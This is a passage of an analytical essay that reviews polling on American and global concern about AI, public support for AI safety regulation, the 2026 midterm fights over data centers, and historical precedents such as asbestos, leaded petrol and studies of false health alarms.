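| I worry that AI may make my job obsolete (workers) | Quinnipiac | 24% (May 2023), 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| I worry that technology could make my job obsolete (workers) | Gallup | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
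| AI presents significant risks to my quality of life | Research!America | about 33% (2020) | 49% (2026) |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | Annenberg | 42% (early 2026) | 39% (summer 2026) |

Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise in expected harm over roughly the same year in which Pew found almost no change in concern. The answer options may explain the difference. Pew offers a middle answer, which people can keep choosing even as they come to expect more harm, while Quinnipiac asks them to choose between good and harm. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who gave no opinion also fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the increase could have come from people who had been undecided.

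The increase has stopped, at least for now. Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm was 53% in September 2026, and Annenberg's three-point drop is within its margin of error.

Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, apparently began its series of AI polls in 2020, before ChatGPT. It asks people to choose between AI's potential to improve their lives and its risks, and the wording mentions job loss, loss of privacy and abuse of data. The share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%. The start date is slightly uncertain because a note under one of the group's charts dates the first survey to August 2023.

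### The fear that AI could end humanity

Far fewer polls track concern about catastrophic AI risk over time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, the national share must have risen.

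Several pollsters asked differently worded questions about AI catastrophe in September 2026. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

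These figures are far higher than the 27% of voters who told The Argument that human extinction from AI was likely. The two results are compatible because people often worry about things they don't expect to happen, as most homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

The September polls also came soon after people in the AI industry publicly warned of AI's dangers, and Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The polls may have measured a temporary peak in concern, as polls did in the weeks after reactor accidents.

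### Which harms people have in mind

Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, covering some areas in early 2026 and others that summer. People were most pessimistic about privacy (69% expected a negative effect), followed by children's safety online (61%), jobs (58%) and the accuracy of news (51%). They were optimistic about medical research, where 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. The list didn't include mass harm or loss of control, so the results can't be used to compare those fears with the others.

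When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people who worry about catastrophe may therefore be thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments rather than systems that escape control.

People name different fears when they describe the risks in their own words. In September 2025 Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed such answers with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. The leading fear was that AI would weaken human abilities and relationships. One teacher worried that children would hand their difficulties over to AI and never learn to struggle with them. A notable share of the answers also mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the fear of machines turning on people came up unprompted.

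Workers are much more worried about jobs in general than about their own. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned about losing their own jobs to it. Teenagers' views of social media showed the same pattern.

Concern about AI's effects on the environment is newer. An AP-NORC poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that this concern had grown among Americans over the past year.

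### Concern and use have grown together

Wider use of AI has not been enough to reduce national concern. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that Quinnipiac found expectations of harm rising. Yam told Wiblin that 34% of adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, twice the share in 2023, yet Pew's measure of concern hardly changed over those two years.

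People were also hearing much more about AI, so using it isn't necessarily what made them worried. Pew data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, show that the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, whose concern also grew a lot after 2023.

Frequent users remain the least pessimistic group in Annenberg's surveys:

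| Share expecting a negative impact on the country | Early 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 34% | 29% |
| Light users | 47% | 40% |
| Non-users | 46% | 54% |

The gap between heavy users and non-users grew from 12 points to 25 in about four months, while the national figure hardly moved. Meanwhile, the share of adults who were heavy users fell from 38% to 34%, and the share who were non-users rose from 16% to 21%. Some people who disliked AI may have stopped using it, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their opinion. Chance may also explain part of the change, because the survey included only about 200 to 250 non-users each time.

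### A similar jump in other countries

Concern rose at about the same time outside the United States. The polling firm Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. According to the AI Index, 39% agreed in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The list of countries changed, but the pattern is almost identical to Pew's. American politics therefore can't be the main reason for the jump in 2023, but the worldwide arrival of ChatGPT could be.

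People can be nervous about AI without thinking it is bad overall. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 55% to 59%.

North Americans and Europeans tend to be more nervous and less excited about AI. People in China and Indonesia are the most excited, and fewer than half of them are nervous. Enthusiastic countries can still become more worried. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year, the most of any country, while excitement rose by two.

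Expectations about jobs may explain some of these differences. About two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expect AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in India, Nigeria, Mexico, Japan and South Korea expect it to create more jobs than it eliminates. This fits Juma's argument that people resist a technology less when they expect to share the gains. But international comparisons are approximate, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people.

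The warnings of September 2026 also drew attention in Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as several of them.

### Low salience, and an election fight over data centers

Very few Americans name AI when asked for the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI, and the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. In July, less than half a percent of the 1,200 adults surveyed named it (Gallup, 2026). Some people who fear losing work to AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1% to 3% gave that answer. An issue can score this low and still have political force, since pollution and climate change together also got about 1%.

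Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, says that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority told exit pollsters that data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were a top issue for them. The results probably differ because one poll had people rank issues and the other had them rate each one.

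Opposition to data centers was widespread. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their communities. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) adds that well-funded groups supporting AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. These results don't show how many votes the issue changed.

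Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of concern about AI. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in its two 2026 surveys. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%, but their expectations of AI's effect on the country did not become more negative. Even among heavy AI users, 60% were opposed. Many people probably object to higher electricity bills or large construction nearby. Local fights over data centers can still keep AI in the news, and they give people worried about AI something to organize around.

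A wider unease may connect the two. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

### Is a party gap opening?

Americans' fear that AI could end humanity now differs by politics, although Wiblin introduced AI as a rare topic that mostly united Americans when he interviewed Yam in September 2025. In YouGov's polls, conservatives were three points more concerned than liberals in 2023, but liberals were 17 points more concerned in 2026. The gap widened entirely because liberals became more worried, since conservatives' concern stayed about the same. This widening is evidence that concern is hardening.

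The parties also differ over the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in September 2026. But these are majorities of both parties, and only 8% of all adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

The parties are much closer on AI's overall effect. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to harm the country, and the gap had not grown since early 2026. Opposition to data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

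Neither party has yet won the public's confidence on AI. In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Democrats may be gaining an advantage on data centers, where NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point lead for them among battleground voters. Climate Power, the campaign group that sponsored the poll, has an interest in that result.

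Some of the gap may reflect who is in power. Only 31% of adults approve of how President Trump is handling AI, and Democrats who distrust his administration have an extra reason to worry about a technology it oversees. If that is the main cause, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. But liberals should stay worried under either party if they have come to see AI as a threat in itself.

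### The early internet

Americans did not fear the internet at first, contrary to the common reply to these polls that people fear every new technology when it arrives. Yam described a Pew poll from 1999, when about 40% of adults were online, in which 62% liked having access to so much information. Some people raised concerns about privacy, and others complained about slow connections, but there was nothing like today's worry about AI. By 2025, ChatGPT had reached a similar share of adults, and half the country was more concerned than excited about AI.

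Pew asked different questions about the internet and AI, and Yam called the comparison "apples and oranges". People chose to go online, but many don't know when they are dealing with AI, and workers can't opt out of being replaced by it. People had also learned from films to fear intelligent machines long before chatbots existed. Still, the internet is a clear counterexample to the claim that new technologies always cause alarm at first, though later polls show that opinion of social media became less favorable.

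Yam suggested that people might worry less about AI if they came to see it as a tool like the calculator, which schools now accept even in advanced mathematics classes. Wiblin agreed that many concerns would fade if AI remained an assistant, but he expected people to stay worried if its abilities kept growing until it was unclear what role humans had left.

### What five years of polls cannot settle

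Very slow fading would not show up in the polls yet. If concern were falling from its 2023 level toward its 2021 level, with the gap halving every 12 years, Pew's figure for 2026 would have been just under 50%, too close to 52% to rule out such a decline. By 2030 the figure would be 47%, and the decline would be fairly clear.

Polls also can't separate the possible causes of the 2023 jump in concern, because ChatGPT's spread, a surge of news coverage and prominent warnings about extinction all came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys.

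A steady national figure can hide many individual changes of mind. Annenberg compared answers the same people gave four months apart about AI's effect on the country, and found a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's answers kept the same positions relative to one another. Some of the difference comes from careless answers, but some people probably changed their minds in opposite directions and canceled each other out. Opinions that still move this much may be easier to shift than the flat trend suggests.

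Above all, the polls don't show how public concern would respond to a major AI accident. The nuclear polls recorded both the shock of an accident and the recovery. AI has had no comparable disaster, so its polls mostly measure how people feel as AI use spreads and news coverage continues. The warnings of September 2026 offer a small test of whether concern lasts. If Quinnipiac asks about human survival again in 2027 and about 73% are still concerned, that concern will look like more than a reaction to a few weeks of headlines.

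## Support for AI safety measures and how well it holds

Far more Americans want AI companies to follow safety rules than expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI down, and 9% were opposed. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the poll doesn't show how many would still want the rule if it raised prices, divided the parties or competed with something they cared about more.

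### Which measures people support

The most popular measures would make companies show that their systems are safe. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults that covered test disclosure, independent review and a federal power to block risky systems. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from the same month. The institute favors regulating AI, so the wording of its questions deserves more scrutiny than most.

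| Measure | Pollster (2026) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of safety tests | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
| Independent review before release | Verasight | 89% | 11% |
| Independent standards, even if they slow AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% | 9% |
| Federal power to block a risky release | Verasight | 80% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% |

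The lower figure for mandatory testing probably reflects the answer options. Verasight counted nobody as undecided, while 16% of the voters the AI Policy Institute polled were unsure. Among the voters who gave an opinion, 85% favored testing.

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly, but they disagree about whether it should stop. Given four options, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A September 2026 CBS News poll likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

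People are less sure who should enforce the rules. 80% of Verasight's respondents would let the federal government block a risky system, but only 49% thought the government should have the final say when it disagreed with a company about safety. Sixteen percent would leave the decision to the company, and 35% weren't sure. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

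People trust AI companies even less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Forty-eight percent chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. The word "independent" may therefore explain some of the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll.

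### Has support grown?

Navigator, a progressive polling project, found that the share of Americans who want more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Support for slowing AI down was already high in 2023. That year, 71% of respondents in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) supported government regulation that slows AI development. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, cites an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of voters preferred slower development. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 77% chose slowing down or stopping, which is only slightly more.

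The wish for slower AI development seems to have lasted for three years without growing much. In 2023, 49% of respondents in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* said AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% in Labow's September 2026 figures. But 19% of the 2023 respondents answered "not sure". Excluding them raises the 2023 figure to 60%, which removes most of the apparent increase.

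### Changing the alternative

The AI Policy Institute tested how much people's answers depend on the options offered. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Another was mandatory safety and security standards.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Standards or a ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |
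| A ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

Support for a ban was 63% against one alternative and 21% against the other, so most of the people behind the 63% seem to have been objecting to an absence of rules. Support for banning local data centers also depended on the alternative, falling from 57% when the data center came with no AI rules to 38% when it came with safety requirements and job protections.

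Support for standards held up much better. Across eight questions on federal oversight, it ranged from 59% to 78%. The question that produced the 78% made regulation easy to choose, because its "no regulation" option left users with all responsibility for illegal activity, which few opponents of regulation propose. When the alternative was voluntary review, which is more realistic, respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%.

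The institute's highest figures, such as the 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, came from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. People tend to agree with survey statements, and these respondents were given no reason to disagree.

Stronger wording reduces support too. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% of voters would put protecting the public first and 19% would put innovation first. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a smaller majority, 59%, chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. About a fifth of the public may therefore want protection without wanting strict rules.

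### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that they would let China overtake the United States, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown for that reason. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes two Change Research polls that asked voters about this trade-off. In March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, a majority preferred them even if the country might lose its lead to China. Most voters in the 2025 poll also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

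Swartz gives no percentages for the trade-off, so we can't tell whether support grew or shrank. Support may have weakened among Republicans. In 2025 a majority of them favored stricter rules, but for 2026 Swartz says only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The questions differed, though, and naming China as the likely winner may have reduced support somewhat.

Other polls also suggest that most people rank safety above competing with other countries on AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control,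 and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

All of these people were judging a loss that hadn't happened, so their answers might change if a Chinese company released a clearly superior system, particularly one with military uses.

### Experiments on policy design and cost

People can endorse safety in general but choose a different policy when they have to weigh several features at once. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this on 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. A proposal's purpose was either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology companies would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one affected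 people's choices.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. But in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (12 ÷ 0.57), so people picked the safety proposal about 61% of the time. That is a clear preference, though much weaker than the 80% to 19% in the Fox News poll. Some of the difference comes from including inattentive respondents in the main analysis, since their random clicks pull the result toward 50%. Some comes from the mix of countries, since the preference was stronger in the United States than in India or China.

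The preference for safety was also 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Legislators and senior officials mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much the rest of the public cares about safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg varied the design of the rules but not their drawbacks. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower AI development, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so to them a slowdown is a benefit. A harder test would randomly vary a drawback that people would feel, such as a higher monthly bill or a two-year wait for a new medical tool, and find where support drops below half. Medicine would be a good area to test because half of Navigator's respondents named health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful.

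### Support among people who aren't worried

If support for AI rules came entirely from worry, AI's heaviest users and biggest admirers should have little interest in them. Several polls report these groups' views, including *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The table combines people who want more regulation with those who say the government regulates AI too little.

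| Group | In the group | Everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily AI users (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | 73% | 76% |
| Frequent AI users (Navigator Research) | 62% | 66% |
| People who love AI (Navigator Research) | 57% | 66% |
| People who expect AI's effect on the country to be very positive (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 43% | 65% |

Heavy use makes little difference. Optimism matters more, but even among Annenberg's greatest optimists, more than four in ten wanted the government to do more. (They were only about 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so that figure could be off by ten points.)

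Annenberg's results also allow a rough estimate of how much support would fall if concern faded. Of the 22% of adults who expected AI's effect to be very negative, 83% said the government was doing too little. Among people who expected equal good and harm, 57% said the same. If everyone in the first group moved to the second and answered as that group did, the share of all adults who say the government is doing too little would fall by 0.22 × 26, or about six points, from 65% to 59%. If the whole country became as optimistic as the most optimistic 7%, support would still be around 43%.

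The calculation assumes that people who stop worrying would think like people who never worried much, which may be wrong. Still, distrust of companies could sustain support for rules after concern fades. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centers, and that this distrust was a key predictor of wanting regulation.

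### What happens once people live with a rule

Support for a safeguard can change once it takes effect. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers, the people with the most to lose from the ban, before and after it began. The smokers' support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants.

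Something similar happened with Stockholm's congestion charge, a fee for driving into or out of the city center at busy times. Only about a third of residents supported it before a seven-month trial in 2006. Traffic fell noticeably, and a narrow majority of the city's voters then chose to keep the charge. Five years later, about 70% supported it. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson found that many residents who had changed their minds believed they had supported it all along.

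But people living under a rule don't always come to support it soon enough to save it. Massachusetts began requiring drivers to wear seat belts in 1986, and voters repealed the law that November. The state passed another in 1994, and voters upheld it. In Gothenburg, Sweden, 57% voted against a congestion charge in 2014, more than a year and a half after it began, though politicians kept it. Studies of rules that lasted will tend to exaggerate how often support grows, because voters can remove an unpopular rule before they get used to it.

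People can want to keep a rule without wanting more rules. The thermostatic model, which holds that demand for more regulation falls once government supplies some, is therefore compatible with what happened in Ireland and Stockholm, even though it seems to predict the opposite. For example, 100 residents might be choosing between current rules, which rate 2 on a ten-point scale of strictness, and a proposed law that rates 7. Thirty want a strictness of 1, 25 want 4, 25 want 6 and 20 want 9. Each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal.

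| Residents who | Before the law | After it, with the same ideals | After it, with every ideal one point stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the law to the old rules | 45 | 45 | 70 |
| Want stricter rules than the current ones | 70 | 20 | 20 |

In the last column, the law has become much more popular while demand for further regulation has collapsed. If an AI law passed, a pollster who then asked only whether people wanted more regulation would report that the public had lost interest. Asking people whether they wanted to keep or repeal the law would show whether that was true.

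Public support for AI safety measures may grow less after they take effect than support for smoking bans and congestion charges did. Customers noticed the cleaner air in pubs, and drivers noticed the shorter queues. If a test stops a dangerous AI system from being released, the public never sees the harm it prevented, but companies can point to the delay. A law requiring such tests might satisfy the demand for regulation without winning many new supporters.

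There is little direct evidence from places that have regulated AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was still preparing its AI Act. Support for legal requirements for AI was strongly correlated with whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate. This fits the thermostatic idea that people judge new rules against what they think already exists. But it is a correlation from a single survey, and a proper test would repeat the questions now that parts of the Act apply.

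### What could erode support

Technology companies and investors have the money for a long campaign against strict AI rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes such rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

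Industry campaigns start with a credibility problem. Forty-three percent of Verasight's respondents thought the rules that AI companies propose for themselves are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and just 9% thought they mainly protect the public. Pro-AI groups also struggled to win in the 2026 midterms despite their spending. But a campaign can succeed without changing public opinion. Scientists helped defeat the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s by lobbying legislators directly, and AI companies can do the same.

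Partisan sorting is a greater threat to public support. How much the parties already differ depends on the question. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans say the government does too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. The AI Policy Institute found a gap of only five points on mandatory standards. The first gap is probably wider because people answering that question are judging a Republican administration as well as AI policy.

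International agreements are a likely source of deeper partisan division. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. A safety measure that depends on a treaty could therefore lose support that a domestic testing law would keep.

Visible benefits could also weaken support, particularly among the young. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required federal review to voluntary review, 15 points below the figure for all voters. If younger people keep these views, support will slowly fall as they replace older voters. But Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, after two years of gradual improvement. The drop was especially large among younger adults, so using AI more has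 not yet made them trust the companies behind it.

### Does broad support decide policy?

Broad support often fails to produce a law. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans favored background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Fewer people opposed the checks, but many of them voted on that issue alone. Support for AI safety measures has the same weakness, since few people choose a candidate based on that issue.

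AI is becoming a more important political issue to Americans. Navigator found that the share who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, although 61% named inflation. Rutgers found that the share angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Angry people are more likely than mildly worried ones to call a legislator or vote on the issue, so this rise may matter more than a few extra points of support for safety measures in a poll.

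Shallow public support may be more effective at stopping unpopular proposals than at passing new laws. Only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute would bar states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although objections from governors and other state officials probably mattered more than polls. That December, President Trump signed an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

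## Reviews of past hazards: when normalization was warranted

Public support for AI safety measures could last for decades even if the measures prove unnecessary, or collapse just as the danger grows. Opinion polls therefore can't show whether public concern is justified. Past hazards can help, because in many cases researchers now know whether the people who raised the alarm were right.

### How often alarms prove false

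Critics of precaution complain that governments restrict harmless things because the public is afraid of them. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner give a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency.

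A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, campaign groups and think tanks to collect 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, or against national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed, and found that only four qualified.

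| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Science not settled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four cases did not involve fear of a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to increase the corn crop because it expected a blight to destroy much of the harvest, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate every American against a swine flu pandemic that never came. In the other two cases, the sweetener saccharin had to carry warning labels from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, and American regulators were long reluctant to approve food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation.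 The WHO concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe to eat, but shoppers remained reluctant to buy it.

The swine flu case shows that a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. The program cost about $224 million, including compensation and legal costs for people who said the vaccine had injured them. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, the program was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11%. Scientists at the time believed that no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so the chance seemed far higher than that. The calculation leaves out deaths from the vaccine's rare side effects.

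Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

Their standard of proof also keeps the count of false alarms low. Showing that something is harmless is so hard that the WHO's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, or 41% of the cases reviewed. At least one case has moved in that direction, since a 2024 review for the WHO by Karipidis and colleagues found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

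The definition also excludes alarms that the public acted on but regulators did not. Vaccination rates in Britain fell because of the false fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. This case isn't among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of regulation, but a count used to judge public concern should include it.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because most of the 88 came from a few books by critics of regulation. One of these books, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, was a source for 28 cases. Critics looking for false alarms should find more of them than a random sample of warnings would contain, so a count of four weakens their case. But the count does not give the base rate of false alarms, because nobody knows how many other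 warnings the critics passed over. Hansen and Tickner go further than their evidence when they conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

A different list gave a very different result. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who examined 31 public controversies about health from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had picked them because they were controversial, not because he thought the warnings were false. With decades of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. With only 31 cases, the true share of false warnings could be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%, even if the cases were a random sample.

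Mazur also found that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners. Hype had no bearing on whether a warning proved valid, so heavy publicity is no reason to dismiss a warning or to believe it. The two reviews contradict both the idea that public alarms are usually groundless and the idea that they almost never are.

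### Warnings that came true

Some hazards became ordinary although people had warned about them from the start.

| Hazard | Early warning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | Weak rules in 1931, full ban adopted in 1998 |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | Phase-out from the 1970s |
| DES in pregnancy (United States) | Late 1930s, from animal studies | Official warning to doctors in 1971 |

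Asbestos, a fibrous mineral, was used in more than 100 fireproof and insulating products within 20 years of the start of large-scale mining. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of ten people who had worked in one room. Nobody checked the claim, and the doctor thought factories had become less dusty.

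A government study in 1930 found lung scarring in 66% of workers who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. The rules that followed covered only parts of manufacturing and had led to two prosecutions by 1968. In the United States, a court struck down a ban in 1991. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that a later ban on the remaining uses of the most common type of asbestos survived a court challenge only in November 2026.

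Asbestos diseases can take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time researchers had measured the harm from one level of dust, factories had reduced the dust, and companies could say that the old results no longer applied. Checking that claim took another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when the cancer evidence was already widely accepted, instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims.

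The British public became alarmed about asbestos late, and the alarm helped. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who had developed an asbestos cancer after working at an asbestos plant for a few months. Richard Doll, who had established in 1955 that asbestos workers had a high risk of lung cancer, criticized the program as unscientific and emotional. But the government responded to the program by tightening the limits on dust, which decades of calmer reports had not led to.

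With leaded petrol, by contrast, the public was alarmed early and then relaxed too soon. General Motors had discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle on busy streets. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory died within days of one another in October 1924, and how newspapers then wrote about "mad gas" and New York banned the fuel.

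At a conference the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer, argued that 27 months of public use would already have revealed any harm. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might lead to disease and urged the government to keep investigating.

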